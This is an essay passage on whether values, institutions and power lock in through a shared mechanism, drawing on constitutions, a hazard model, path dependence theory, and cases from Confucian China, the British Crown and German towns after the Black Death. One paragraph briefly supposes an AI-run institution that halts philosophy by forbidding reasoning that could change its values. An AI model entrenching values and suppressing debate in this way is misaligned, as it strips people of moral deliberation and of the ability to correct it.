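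Some of the danger to dictators has already declined. Jacob Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. He attributes the rise to longer lives and a lower risk of removal, rather than to later entry into office. We can't tell from rulers' ages whether their doctrines have also become more durable.

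Less is known about the effect of turnover among ordinary citizens. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill draws on the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science progresses when older generations die and younger ones with better views replace them. If morality works the same way, an immortal population would lose an important source of moral change. Sandberg considers the evidence for Planck's principle mixed, and he expects culture and institutional design to matter more than age. When he married a man, his grandmother, who was 107 at the time of the interview, remarked that these were modern times. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, recalled a British study in which people's political views were changeable in youth, steady in middle age and changeable again after retirement. Since some people do revise their values late in life, it is unclear how much the end of death would slow moral change.

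### How long constitutions last

Constitutions have dates of adoption and replacement, so their lifespans are easier to measure than those of moralities. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that only half last more than 19 years. Their 2007 paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, gives a mean lifespan of 17 years across all countries since 1789. Wars and other crises are a common danger to constitutions, and the 2007 paper also treats the executive's ambition as a principal threat to the constitutional order.

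The average lifespan of constitutions differs widely between regions. *Well constituted constitutions* (2007), a University of Illinois article on the same research project, reports that a typical constitution lasts about 10 years in Africa, 12.4 in Latin America, 19 in Asia and 32 in western Europe. Haiti writes a new one about every three years. The article also notes that socialist constitutions tended to follow the arrival of new leaders, in the Soviet Union in 1936 and 1977 and in China in 1982. This would link succession to institutions as well as to ideology, but only loosely, since Leonid Brezhnev had led the Soviet Union for thirteen years before it adopted the 1977 constitution.

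Constitutions thus last about as long as Sandberg's dictators, or a little longer, and war and intrigue threaten both, which gives some support to the common-mechanism argument. However, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found protections that have no obvious counterpart for rulers or creeds. A constitution lasts longer if many groups took part in adopting it, if its text is specific, and if it is easy to amend. Only 14 of the roughly 900 national constitutions ever enacted have lasted a hundred years, and Norway's is one of them. In The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton attribute its survival to how easy it is to change.

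Norway's case also shows that lifespan is an awkward measure of lock-in. Its constitution was never hard to amend, and it has survived for two centuries because Norwegians kept changing it. An institution that changes this easily is not frozen. The figures for constitutions count only replacements, so they exclude much of the change that institutional lock-in would prevent.

### A model with five forces

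Two numbers matter for each force: how often it strikes, and how likely it is to change a given feature when it does. War may come equally often to Norway and to its neighbours without being equally dangerous to their constitutions. A simple model multiplies the two numbers for every force and adds up the results:

h = Σ (rate of force i × chance that force i changes the feature)

Here h is the hazard rate, which Elkins used in I-CONnect's *Are constitutions like marriage* (2009) to compare the ending of constitutions with divorce. As with Maren's yearly risks, the expected duration is 1/h if the forces are independent and their rates and chances stay constant.

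The following example uses invented numbers for a society with five forces for change. The fifth is argument, through which people persuade one another to adopt new views. "Power" means rule by a group and its chosen successors, so a leader's death endangers that rule only if the group loses control of the succession.

| Force | Strikes per century | Chance of changing who has power | Chance of changing institutions | Chance of changing values |
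|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Succession | 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Technology | 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Rebellion | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Argument | 1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

For power, conquest contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 changes per century. Succession and technology also contribute 0.4 each, rebellion 0.5 and argument 0.05. The total is 1.75 per century, so the ruling group can expect to last 100/1.75, or about 57 years. The same calculation gives 2.1 changes per century for institutions and 1.95 for values. The next table shows the expected durations, first with all five forces and then with some of them gone.

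| Forces still at work | Power | Institutions | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 57 years | 48 years | 51 years |
| Technology and argument | 222 years | 125 years | 83 years |
| Argument only | 2,000 years | 500 years | 250 years |

With all five forces at work, ruling groups, institutions and values in this society each last about half a century, but they change for different reasons. Conquest and rebellion account for more than half of the risk that a ruling group loses power, but less than a tenth of the risk that values change. So the similar lifespans of real dictators and real constitutions are poor evidence that the two depend on the same things.

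Power, institutions and values all last longer once conquest, succession and rebellion disappear, but by very different factors. When technology also stops causing change, power is expected to last 35 times as long as at the start, institutions more than 10 times as long and values about 5 times as long. The chance of lasting another thousand years is then about 61 per cent for power, 14 per cent for institutions and 2 per cent for values.

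The three also freeze at different times. If we call a feature frozen once its expected lifetime reaches 200 years, power freezes as soon as conquest, succession and rebellion end. Institutions and values freeze only when technological change ends, which might be centuries later. With a threshold of 1,000 years, only power ever freezes. None of the three comes near the million years that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have in mind, since even power has an expected lifetime of only 2,000 years when argument is its one remaining threat.

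So the loss of shared forces for change pushes values, institutions and power towards greater stability, but they won't necessarily freeze at the same time or to the same degree.

Different numbers would change the details. The chance that conquest changes values is low here because we assume that most conquerors share the broad morality of the people they defeat. If most resembled the Spanish in Mexico, and the chance were 0.8, values would initially last about 43 years instead of 51, and ending conquest would prolong them a good deal more. With the original numbers, ending succession alone would raise the expected duration of power from 57 years to 74 and of values from 51 to 74, so in this society, as in Caplan's account, death matters more to values than to power.

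A more serious weakness is the assumption that the forces are independent. Caplan thinks succession moderated totalitarian regimes mainly because the heirs of Stalin and Mao had seen something better in freer countries. Without those examples, they might have carried on as before. Suppose a world government ended both conquest and foreign examples, and the chance of a succession changing values then fell from 0.15 to 0.05. Values would last about 67 years, compared with 53 if the chance stayed at 0.15. When forces depend on one another like this, losing one weakens others, so the case for a general freeze is stronger than the simple sum implies.

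But interaction with other states can also affect values and power in opposite ways. In the same chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Caplan considers the "hermit kingdom", a regime such as North Korea or communist Albania that cuts off contact with foreigners. For a few generations its ideology is safer, because its future leaders are less likely to pick up foreign ideas. But the country also learns and grows so slowly that its neighbours may eventually be able to remove the regime at little risk to themselves. Orwell imagined the opposite case, in which three totalitarian states keep up one another's ideological fervour through perpetual war, so peace might make their values more likely to change.

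### Would argument end too?

Someone who thinks lock-in is one phenomenon can accept all these numbers and reply that they describe an unfinished process. In the example, argument is the only force for change that remains. If every force disappeared, h would be zero for power, institutions and values, and all three would last forever.

The arithmetic is correct, but the reply doesn't show that values, institutions and power have anything special in common. In a society where nothing ever caused change, spelling and hairstyles would last for ever too. The reply also depends on argument ending, which is harder to foresee than the end of ageing or invention.

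Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman come closest to the unifier's position in the Forethought report, where they suggest that the world's values might settle by default, without anyone working to stabilise them, if four conditions held together: technological maturity, human immortality, an easy way to give AI systems any goal and keep them to it, and AI systems that are equally good at gaining resources and influence whatever their final goals. Under the last condition, values would not spread merely because they made their holders more successful. But people could still persuade one another under all four conditions. For example, immortal citizens of a technologically mature society could read a book about the treatment of animals and change their minds.

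Argument might even speed up, because AI systems could think much faster than humans. MacAskill expects rapid progress in AI to bring discoveries that could upset the balance of power, including highly persuasive ideologies. Suppose that argument is the only force left in the invented society, but it strikes ten times a century instead of once. Power would then last an average of 200 years, institutions 50 and values only 25. Compared with when all five forces were present, the ruling group would be more than three times as secure, while values would change twice as fast.

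Values could also stop changing because arguments about them had succeeded. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow that people who thought for long enough might end up with similar ideas about what is good, perhaps because there are moral truths to find. If this outcome was predictable from the start, it doesn't count as a lock-in under their definition, because it would barely reduce their well-informed observer's uncertainty. Agreement also wouldn't settle who rules, because people can share ideas about what is good and still compete for office.

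The remaining possibility is that somebody stops moral debate. MacAskill notes that moral progress often depends on open debate, where people are pressed to justify their views to those who disagree. A dictator faces no such pressure and need never hear an opposing view. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a more thorough method, in which an institution run by AI systems would halt philosophy by forbidding any reasoning that might change its values. Somebody has to decide on such a ban and keep enforcing it, whereas people want to cure ageing for reasons unrelated to lock-in, and inventions may run out whatever anyone wants.

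## What holds each of the three in place?

On the common-mechanism view, rulers, rules and creeds last because whatever used to end them is gone. The main rival view is that they usually last because something preserves them, and that this sustaining mechanism differs from case to case. An example is officials enforcing a ban on moral argument.

A ball on a level floor stays where it is because nothing pushes it. A room with a thermostat stays at 20 degrees all winter because the heating replaces the warmth that escapes. Both seem equally constant to someone who checks once a day, but they respond differently to a disturbance. If someone kicks the ball, it comes to rest in a new place and stays there, while a room that has cooled through an open window warms up again. If the power fails, the room gets cold but the ball doesn't move.

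Maren's ruling families might resemble either. Suppose a scandal forces two of the nine off the Council. If their replacements are still there a generation later, the families had probably lasted only because nothing had disturbed them. If the other seven bring the two back within a year, the families could defend their position all along.

In the hazard model, the disappearance of a force for change makes disruptions less frequent, while a sustaining mechanism makes each disruption less likely to cause change. A country can therefore keep its rulers through wars, successions and inventions if they are good enough at surviving them, even long before technological maturity. But sustaining mechanisms need upkeep, such as pay for soldiers and teachers for schools, so relying on them also gives a regime a new way to fail.

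### Mahoney's four mechanisms

The sociologist James Mahoney, in *Path dependence in historical sociology* (2000), described several mechanisms that can reproduce an institution over time. The political scientist Kathleen Thelen (2013) credits him with clarifying the subject by separating explanations based on utility, function, power and legitimacy. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, draws on both to add that anyone who knows what keeps an institution going also has a good idea of what could end it. The possibilities for Maren's charter might look like this.

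| Mechanism | Why the charter lasts | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Those who could replace it gain more by keeping it | A better alternative, or a cheaper way to switch |
| Function | Courts, trade and tax collection depend on it | Changes in the economy or the state that make it unnecessary |
| Power | A group that benefits from it protects it | The decline of that group |
| Legitimacy | People think it is right | A change in what they believe |

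A persuasive pamphlet against the charter would threaten it if people upheld the charter because they thought it legitimate, but would do little if a militia enforced it. A boom in foreign trade might make the charter obsolete without changing anyone's opinion of it.

Knowing what created an institution may not help us much to identify which of these mechanisms sustains it. Thelen traces this observation to the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who made it in 1968. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, gives an example from Jacob Hacker's history of American health care. During the Second World War, wage controls stopped firms in the United States from raising pay but allowed them to offer better benefits, so many began to provide health insurance. Firms continued to provide it after the controls ended, because workers had come to expect it and a health-care system was developing that served firms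 rather than individuals.

### Power and values

Mahoney's mechanisms were meant for institutions, but two of them apply easily to power. Utility explains why a provincial governor may put up with the Council, if he calculates that he is better off under it than in revolt. Legitimacy is the explanation if people think the families earned their seats by winning the war. Function fits less well, because it tends to explain why an office exists rather than who holds it. If only the Council can settle disputes between the provinces, we know why Maren has a Council, but not why the same nine families sit on it.

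Explanations based on power risk being circular. Saying that the families stay in power because a powerful group protects them explains nothing if they are that group. Pierson describes a process that would avoid this problem. People with political authority can use it to change the rules in ways that increase their authority, so a small initial advantage may become a very large one. He considers this quite distinct from the sources of persistence that economists had identified. Drawing on John Gaventa's study of an Appalachian valley, he also argues that the process makes power harder to see. At first one side has to impose its will openly. Later its opponents expect to lose and stop trying, and eventually they may no longer recognise that they have a grievance. A historian who judged the strength of Maren's Council by its number of arrests might therefore mistake its most secure period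 for its weakest.

When applied to values, the explanation from legitimacy becomes circular. On this account, Maren's people believe that loyalty comes first because they believe it right to put loyalty first, which doesn't explain why they keep believing it. Utility better explains why people profess a creed than why they believe it. A merchant who praises loyalty because his customers expect it will stop when they no longer expect it. As for function, the creed may well make Maren cheaper to govern, but a creed doesn't survive merely because it is useful to a government. Somebody has to notice the benefit and pay for schools to teach the creed, or loyal communities have to outlast disloyal ones. Pierson similarly warns that many institutions may have arisen by accident rather than for the purpose they now serve.

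Those in power can stop people from voicing a rival creed without changing what they privately believe, at least for a time. When applied to values, Mahoney's scheme lacks an account of how people acquire and keep convictions. Pierson offers part of that account. Politics has no equivalent of prices for judging whether a policy is working, and years may pass between an action and its results, so people tend to accept information that fits their existing "mental maps" and filter out information that doesn't. Building a view of the world takes effort, and people share theirs with friends and allies, so it becomes hard to abandon.

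This explains ideologies better than it explains moral values. Evidence could refute the belief that high tariffs make a country rich, so that belief needs a filter to protect it. The belief that loyalty matters more than honesty doesn't predict anything that evidence could contradict, so it doesn't need one. Pierson also quotes the sociologist Karl Mannheim's remark that early impressions tend to become a person's natural view of the world. If so, early impressions fix the outlook of individuals, and a society keeps the same outlook only if each new generation receives the same impressions. In Maren, schools and temples pass these on, while nothing in the charter or in the Council's method of filling vacancies does anything comparable.

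### Increasing returns as a shared mechanism

Pierson nevertheless thinks that collective action, institutions, authority and people's understanding of politics share an important tendency toward increasing returns, meaning that each step along a path makes another step in the same direction more likely. His unifying claim proposes one type of active process, unlike the common-mechanism argument, which relies on the absence of threats.

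The economist Brian Arthur listed four conditions that produce increasing returns in technology, and Douglass North, another economist, applied them to institutions. All four could hold for Maren's charter. It was expensive to set up, since the provinces had to build courts and train judges. Lawyers have since learned how to work with it. Its value to each province depends on whether the others keep observing it. And because everyone expects it to last, people sign contracts and choose careers that would suffer if it ended.

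Pierson argues that these processes are often stronger in politics than in markets. A firm with a bad product may lose its customers within a year, but a bad constitution seldom faces a rival that can take its citizens. Politicians have short time horizons, and the drawbacks of changing course usually come immediately while the benefits come much later. When an adviser asked David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, to deal with the long-term finances of Social Security, he reportedly declined to spend political capital on what would be “some other guy's problem” in 2010. People who write political rules also deliberately make them hard to change. Some do this because they fear what their rivals would do in office. Others want to make their own promises believable, as when a king gives parliament control over taxes so that his subjects will dare to invest.

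Pierson's evidence includes the political scientist Theda Skocpol's survey of voluntary associations in the United States. She identified 58 that had at some time enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population, or half that for groups open to only one sex. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above the threshold for at least five decades, and 10 were still above it when she wrote in 1999. Pierson attributes this durability to positive feedback, but figures like these show only how long the associations stayed large. They would look much the same if some associations had offered something Americans continued to want.

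The vocabulary makes such evidence harder to interpret, because writers use several terms for related but different causes. Page separates four of them, and an earlier draft, Page's *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence* (2005), illustrates each with QWERTY, the usual arrangement of letters on an English keyboard:

- **Increasing returns:** the more often people make a choice, the greater its benefits. As manufacturers sold more QWERTY typewriters, the cost of marketing them fell.
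- **Self-reinforcement:** a choice brings into being other forces or institutions that encourage people to stick to it. Typing textbooks taught the QWERTY layout.
- **Positive feedback:** one person's choice gives a bonus to others who make the same choice. A QWERTY typist could use another QWERTY owner's machine.
- **Lock-in:** one choice becomes better than any other because enough people have already made it.

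Page defines "lock-in" much more narrowly than is common in writing about the long-term future. A family that rules by terror is not locked in by his definition, since its subjects would be better off without it. His definition also doesn't require the result to last, because a new invention could make another choice better again.

### A few draws from an urn

The standard model of increasing returns is the Pólya urn. It starts with one maroon ball and one brown ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. The following table shows one possible sequence of opening draws.

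| Draw | Colour | Chance of that colour | Urn afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maroon | 1/2 | 2 maroon, 1 brown |
| 2 | Maroon | 2/3 | 3 maroon, 1 brown |
| 3 | Maroon | 3/4 | 4 maroon, 1 brown |
| 4 | Brown | 1/5 | 4 maroon, 2 brown |

The chance of this sequence is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, or 1 in 20. If the brown ball had come before the three maroon ones, the chance would also have been 1 in 20 (1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5), and the urn would have ended up with the same contents. So the numbers of maroon and brown draws affect the future, but their order doesn't. Page calls this "phat dependence", an anagram of "path", and reserves "path dependence" for processes in which order can matter too.

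The proportions in the urn eventually settle, and they can settle at any value. Once the urn holds 600 maroon balls and 400 brown, another brown ball lowers the maroon share only from 60 per cent to about 59.9. But if someone added 500 brown balls, the maroon share would drop to 40 per cent and have no tendency to recover. The best-known model of self-reinforcing history thus produces stability through accumulation, without any process that corrects disturbances.

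The brown balls also never disappear from the urn, so alternative paths stay open. Crouch and Farrell (2002) make this point about the original urn model in *Breaking the Path of Institutional Development*, and suggest that people can turn to those paths when they see a need. They object to deterministic accounts of path dependence, which they say have trouble explaining change. One such account is Mahoney's, quoted in *Path dependency and contingency* (2012), which reserves the term for sequences in which chance events set off patterns with “deterministic properties”.

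Page has another urn that does correct disturbances. After each draw, someone adds a ball of the opposite colour, so an excess of maroon makes brown more common. This urn would recover from the prank and return to equal numbers. But it would do so whatever its early draws had been, so its history has no permanent effect. A country could combine the two patterns if accident determined who won a civil war and the winners then built a means of restoring their rule after every setback.

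In another example, given in a footnote, Page describes an urn whose outcome becomes permanent by elimination. The urn starts with ten maroon balls and ten brown ones, and each of the first nineteen balls drawn is thrown away. After that, the one remaining ball comes up every time. Drawing maroon first lowers the chance of drawing maroon next from 1/2 to 9/19, which is the opposite of increasing returns. A civil war in which factions destroyed one another until only one was left would work similarly, and the survivors might need no further protection.

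Over very long periods, it matters a great deal whether a process eliminates the alternatives or only holds them off. Page emphasises the Ergodic Theorem, which applies to processes with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. If such a process can get from any state to any other, however unlikely the route, its long-run distribution of outcomes is the same wherever it starts. Suppose the Council's defences hold the families' risk of losing power to 1 in 10,000 each year. The families would then have about a 90 per cent chance of unbroken rule for a thousand years, but only about 1 chance in 22,000 for a hundred thousand years. To last for millions of years, they would have to eliminate every possible challenger or keep improving their defences.

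### The QWERTY dispute

Paul David and Brian Arthur made the typewriter keyboard a famous example of small historical accidents deciding a lasting outcome. QWERTY gained an early lead, typists learned it, and buyers then wanted machines that typists could use. On this account, a technology can win without being the best in the long run.

According to Pierson, critics of such cases deny that superior technologies really lost, and the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1995 that only "remediable" path dependence matters. They saw no sense in calling a result inefficient if nobody could have known at the time that another choice would turn out better. And if people can foresee that another product will be better, investors have a reason to support it until it catches on, so markets should rarely stay stuck with a worse one.

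Pierson replies that this defence of markets has little bearing on politics, because no one can patent a better constitution or sell shares in its future benefits. He adds that even an unavoidable mistake matters when explaining why a society developed as it did. His reply answers the objection about remedies but doesn't show that QWERTY, or any particular constitution, is worse than what might have replaced it.

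Page disputes the explanation on different grounds. He imagines a salesman offering five people QWERTY machines and machines with a rival layout. If each QWERTY sale makes QWERTY more attractive but has no effect on the rival, QWERTY's early lead makes no difference, because everybody eventually buys one of each. The early lead does matter if each sale only makes the other layout less attractive. Once the three keenest buyers own QWERTY machines, none of the five will pay for the rival. If one of those three starts with the rival instead, the rival can finish ahead, by two machines to one. In this model, then, early purchases have a lasting effect only if they make the alternative less attractive, as they do in practice when a buyer needs only one typewriter.

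Increasing returns can occur even where history makes no lasting difference. Electric cars at first outsold petrol cars in the United States, and both became cheaper to produce as sales grew. Page thinks petrol cars would still have won almost every time, because petrol was easier to supply to a mostly rural population. An outcome this predictable would hardly count as a lock-in by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition.

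All these accounts are compatible with people still using QWERTY. Economists have disagreed for decades about why even an ordinary keyboard has survived, so the age of a dynasty or a religion is poor evidence of what keeps it in place.

### Three dystopias

What prevents change can also depend on who wants the current state of affairs. In *The precipice*, Ord divides the terrible civilisations from which humanity could not recover into three kinds. Hardly anyone wants an undesired dystopia, but its inhabitants can't coordinate to leave it. A small group wants an enforced dystopia and imposes it on everybody else. Most people want a desired dystopia, so nobody needs to force it on them.

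Any of these three obstacles could keep Maren's charter, its rulers or its creed in place. Still, failed coordination seems typical of institutions, coercion of power, and agreement of values, though Ord doesn't make this connection.

| Obstacle | Charter | Nine families | Creed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed coordination | The provinces all want a new charter but can't agree on one | Most people want the families gone, but no one will rebel first | Most people doubt the creed, but each thinks the others believe it |
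| Coercion | Soldiers arrest people who campaign for amendments | Soldiers arrest rival candidates | Censors ban rival teachings |
| Agreement | People like the charter | People like the families | People believe the creed |

The parallel is closest for values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman count values as locked in only if powerful actors hold them. Censorship can explain why farmers hear no other doctrine, but it can't so easily explain why the people who command the censors believe the official one. The councillors might intimidate one another, so that all nine keep professing a faith that none of them still holds. That would be a coordination failure within the Council, which a single frank conversation could end.

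The parallel is weaker for institutions. A constitution may survive because it is popular or because the army protects it, as easily as because its opponents fail to coordinate. Power is a mixed case, because coercion often depends on people failing to coordinate against it. A few thousand soldiers can control a million people who dislike them, but only as long as those people don't act together.

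Still, the three obstacles call for different remedies. Pierson notes that the British government brought about a switch to metric units that people acting separately in a market might never have managed. The costs of switching were fairly low, and the main difficulty was getting everybody to switch at the same time, so a strong authority helped. Under an enforced dystopia, a strong authority is the obstacle, and its subjects need ways to weaken it. Where nearly everyone agrees, neither more authority nor less would help much, because people would have to be persuaded to change their minds.

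### Do all sustaining mechanisms weaken challengers?

Someone who believes that lock-in is one phenomenon can accept that different mechanisms sustain it but argue that they all weaken challengers. Informers weaken plotters, schools weaken rival creeds, and the difficulty of switching weakens proposals for a new charter. On this view, a society can end up without effective opposition either because the forces for change disappear or because people actively defend the status quo.

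The literature on path dependence gives the reply some support. Graebner-Radkowitsch and Kapeller write in *Path Dependence* that a theoretical understanding of it can be synthesised as a general mechanism. Page is more specific, arguing that the exclusion of other options drives path dependence in technology, law and the location of cities alike. In one of his models, a decision-maker considers a series of projects and can't cancel any she has approved. Page proves that if the projects only ever help one another, a suitable decision rule makes the same choices whatever order they arrive in, so the order can have an unavoidable effect only if at least one project gets in another's way.

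This result is precise, but "getting in the way" covers many kinds of effect. Page includes limits on money, space, time, power and attention, and admits that the full range is hard to characterise. He also considers these effects necessary but not sufficient for path dependence in his model, so their presence doesn't show that anything will persist.

Failed coordination raises a more direct difficulty. Suppose each of Maren's five provinces has drafted a new charter, and each draft has money, lawyers and enthusiastic supporters. The old charter survives because no province will consent to another's draft, and a sixth strong proposal might make agreement even harder. The number of strong challengers is therefore part of what keeps the old charter in place. Even if we describe them as weakening one another, anyone who acted on the slogan by giving them all more support would help keep the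 old charter in force.

Other features last even when nothing weakens their opponents. Norwegians, for instance, can adopt a critic's proposal by amending their constitution instead of replacing it. In a society where people agree, dissidents may have newspapers, meeting halls and seats in parliament, and still persuade nobody. If we call these dissidents weak simply because they fail, the reply becomes true by definition, as does a theory that counts anything that would have ended a regime as a force for change.

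A mechanism can also protect one feature while making another easier to challenge. If the Council suspends the courts to imprison its rivals, the families become safer but the charter becomes less secure. If it allows free debate about the succession to avoid a civil war, it might strengthen the charter but weaken the creed. Whether the three features share a mechanism therefore depends on the society. Informers who report plotters, reformers and heretics would be a shared mechanism for as long as they stayed loyal.

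## What does history show about values, institutions and power outlasting one another?

If a single mechanism held rulers, rules and creeds in place, all three would tend to fall when it failed. Some collapses fit this pattern, such as the Spanish conquest of Mexico, which ended an empire, its government and its official religion within a few decades. But in other places one of the three has outlived another by centuries. Power outlasted doctrine when the Chinese Communist Party dropped much of Maoism and went on ruling. Values, offices and family fortunes have also survived the states they were once tied to.

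### Confucianism and the Chinese dynasties

Many schools of philosophy competed in China before its unification. Confucians taught respect for parents and obedience to rulers. Their main rivals, the Mohists, thought people should care about others as much as about themselves, while the Legalists favoured heavy punishments and a strong state. According to a script about MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* by the video channel A Happier World, the Qin, who leaned towards Legalism, conquered China in 221 BC and took strong measures against every competing school. Their dynasty ended fifteen years later. By the same account, Confucianism then became the favourite, and all later dynasties embraced it until the last one fell in 1912.

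The channel's makers call Confucianism in imperial China a great example of value lock-in. Han emperors began to favour Confucian scholars in the second century BC, and the doctrine's official standing lasted about two thousand years. Rulers changed many times in that period. The Mongols conquered China in the thirteenth century and the Manchus in the seventeenth, and both eventually chose officials through examinations on Confucian texts. Conquest repeatedly changed who had power but seldom changed the official morality. Conquerors needed Chinese officials to collect taxes, and a doctrine of obedience suited them as well as it had suited the dynasties they overthrew.

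Dynasties varied in how far they embraced Confucianism, and the doctrine itself changed. In the centuries of division after the Han, many rulers favoured Buddhism or Daoism, and Song dynasty scholars later reworked Confucian teaching so thoroughly that historians call the result Neo-Confucianism. The evidence that historians can follow across the whole period is mainly official texts, rites and examinations. Nobody surveyed Tang peasants about whether they put duty to their parents first, so Confucianism's two thousand years are better evidence of how long governments endorsed it than of how many people believed it.

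The case separates values from power better than it separates values from institutions. The office of emperor lasted as long as the doctrine did, and so did an appointed bureaucracy that the Han had largely taken over from the Qin. The Qin system of government therefore outlived both the Qin dynasty and its official philosophy. A study of the Kuba Kingdom in central Africa suggests that institutions don't always strengthen the habits they demand of people, but in China institutions and values seem to have helped each other last. The examinations gave ambitious families a reason to teach their sons Confucian texts, and men who had risen by mastering those texts had a reason to defend the examinations.

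The court abolished the examinations in 1905, and Confucianism lost what remained of its official position soon after the last emperor abdicated in 1912. Its later history is better evidence that the values could survive alone. The Communist government suppressed Confucianism after 1949, but according to A Happier World it remained popular and is now reviving.

### The British Crown

The British monarchy has outlived the power that once went with it. Charles I governed without Parliament for eleven years. His opponents executed him in 1649 after a civil war, and England had no king until his son returned in 1660. It has had a monarch ever since, apart from a few weeks in the winter of 1688–89. Charles III still opens Parliament, appoints the prime minister and gives his assent to every new law, much as his predecessors did in the seventeenth century.

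Queen Anne was the last British monarch to refuse assent to a bill, in 1708, and the bill concerned only a militia for Scotland. The legal power to refuse a bill has survived for more than three centuries without anyone using it. Historians usually count William IV as the last monarch to dismiss a government with a majority in the House of Commons, in 1834. Since 1708, the right to vote has spread from a small minority of men to nearly all adults, and the Stuart kings' claim to rule by divine right has disappeared from politics.

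The Crown outlasted ruling families as well. In 1701 Parliament kept the office hereditary but settled the succession on the Protestant House of Hanover, passing over dozens of Catholics with better claims by descent.

Whether the Crown counts as a lasting institution depends on how finely we describe it. The title, the ceremonies and many of the legal forms are old, but the rules about who actually decides have changed almost completely. As with Norway's constitution, people could change it a great deal without abolishing it. Its loss of power may have protected it, because a monarch who blocks no laws gives few people an urgent reason to want a republic. The Crown has also never been hard to abolish in the way that Maren's charter is hard to amend, since Parliament could end the monarchy by passing an ordinary law. The institution's form has lasted, but that is weaker than institutional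 lock-in.

### German towns after the Black Death

It is harder to measure how long attitudes last. The best-known attempt is *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), by the economists Voigtländer and Voth. When the Black Death reached Europe, Christians accused Jews of poisoning the wells and, in many German towns, murdered them. Voigtländer and Voth identified 325 towns that had Jewish communities both then and between the world wars, and that have clear records for the plague years. Pogroms took place in 235 of these towns (72 per cent) between 1348 and 1350.

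They reasoned that the plague, and later the defeat of 1918, made violence against Jews more likely everywhere in Germany, so it should have broken out where hatred was strongest. If that hatred had lasted, the same towns should have seen violence in both periods, almost six hundred years apart.

| Measure of antisemitism | Towns without a plague-era pogrom | Towns with one |
|---|---|---|
| Pogrom in the 1920s | 1 of 88 towns (1.1%) | 19 of 232 towns (8.2%) |
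| Nazi share of the vote, May 1928 | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Deportations per 100 Jewish residents | 24.2 | 35.6 |
| Letters to *Der Stürmer*, an antisemitic Nazi newspaper, per 10,000 people | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Towns where attackers damaged or destroyed a synagogue in 1938 | 79.1% | 93.8% |

Voigtländer and Voth prefer the 1928 election to later ones because the Nazi Party campaigned openly on antisemitism at the time and later toned it down to attract the middle class. The link between medieval pogroms and the Nazi vote weakened in 1930 and had vanished by 1933.

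Between the two dates these towns had belonged to the Holy Roman Empire, to various principalities and kingdoms, to the German Empire and to the Weimar Republic. Many had also changed from Catholic to Protestant. Jewish communities had largely disappeared from Germany by 1550 and did not return in larger numbers until the seventeenth century, so for long periods the towns had no Jewish inhabitants. Hatred of Jews could apparently persist there without a stable government or a local Jewish population.

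Voigtländer and Voth think that parents passed antisemitism on to their children, and that it survived because few people moved. Before about 1820, newcomers made up only around 2 per cent of a typical small town's population in each generation, so most inhabitants in the 1920s probably had ancestors there in 1350. Local customs may have helped. The Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated its 1337 attack on the Jews every year until 1968.

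In towns of the Hanseatic League, a trading alliance in northern Germany, medieval pogroms had essentially no power to predict antisemitism in the twentieth century. The link was also much weaker in southern towns that had been open to trade and in cities that grew quickly after 1750. Cities such as Essen, Berlin and Düsseldorf owed most of their growth to migrants, who brought their attitudes from elsewhere. Openness to trade made attitudes harder to predict from a town's past, but it didn't clearly make people more tolerant, since the southern trading towns were about as antisemitic on average as their neighbours.

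These values survived wars and revolutions that overthrew governments, but were disrupted by migration that overthrew none. Among these cases, this is the most direct evidence that the threats to values can differ from the threats to institutions and rulers.

But the figures measure differences between towns, and towns could keep the same order from most to least hostile while the whole country became far more or far less hostile. Most towns with a medieval pogrom had none in the 1920s. The Nazi share of the national vote rose from 2.6 per cent in 1928 to about 44 per cent in March 1933, so attitudes with medieval roots coexisted with a political upheaval that took five years.

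The attitudes also belonged mainly to ordinary townspeople. In Basle the authorities did not at first intend to persecute the Jews, but citizens marched on the city hall and made the council swear to burn them. In Strasbourg, according to an account that historians dispute, a crowd led by the butchers' and tanners' guilds deposed a council that had tried to protect the Jews. Under Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition, only the values of powerful actors can count as a value lock-in. A crowd that could depose a council had some power, but for most of the six centuries the people with these attitudes did not govern Germany.

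### Kelly's criticism of persistence studies

Many economic studies link a place's distant past to its present, and Morgan Kelly of University College Dublin doubts most of them. Kelly (2019) opened *The standard errors of persistence*, a column for general readers, by asking whether medieval pogroms really did “prefigure Nazi zealotry”.

He objects that neighbouring places tend to be alike. Twenty villages in one valley may share a dialect, a religion, a type of farming and a newspaper, so they provide much less information than twenty villages scattered across a continent. A statistical test that treats them as twenty independent cases will make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Broad geographical patterns cause a related problem. If incomes happen to rise from south to north, and some medieval custom happens to become more common in the same direction, the two will be correlated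 even if neither has affected the other.

Kelly and the econometrician Timothy Conley demonstrated the first problem with simulated data in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024). They scattered 250 imaginary towns across a square and gave each one a "historical" and a "modern" value. They generated the two sets of values independently, but made nearby towns resemble each other. They then calculated the t-statistic, which is the size of an estimated effect divided by its standard error. Researchers usually take a t-statistic above about 2 as evidence of a real effect, because chance alone should produce one only about 5 per cent of the time. In these simulations 38 per cent of t-statistics exceeded 2, and 8 per cent exceeded 4, though the historical values had no effect on the modern ones. Keeping false positives to 5 per cent would have required a threshold of 4.4.

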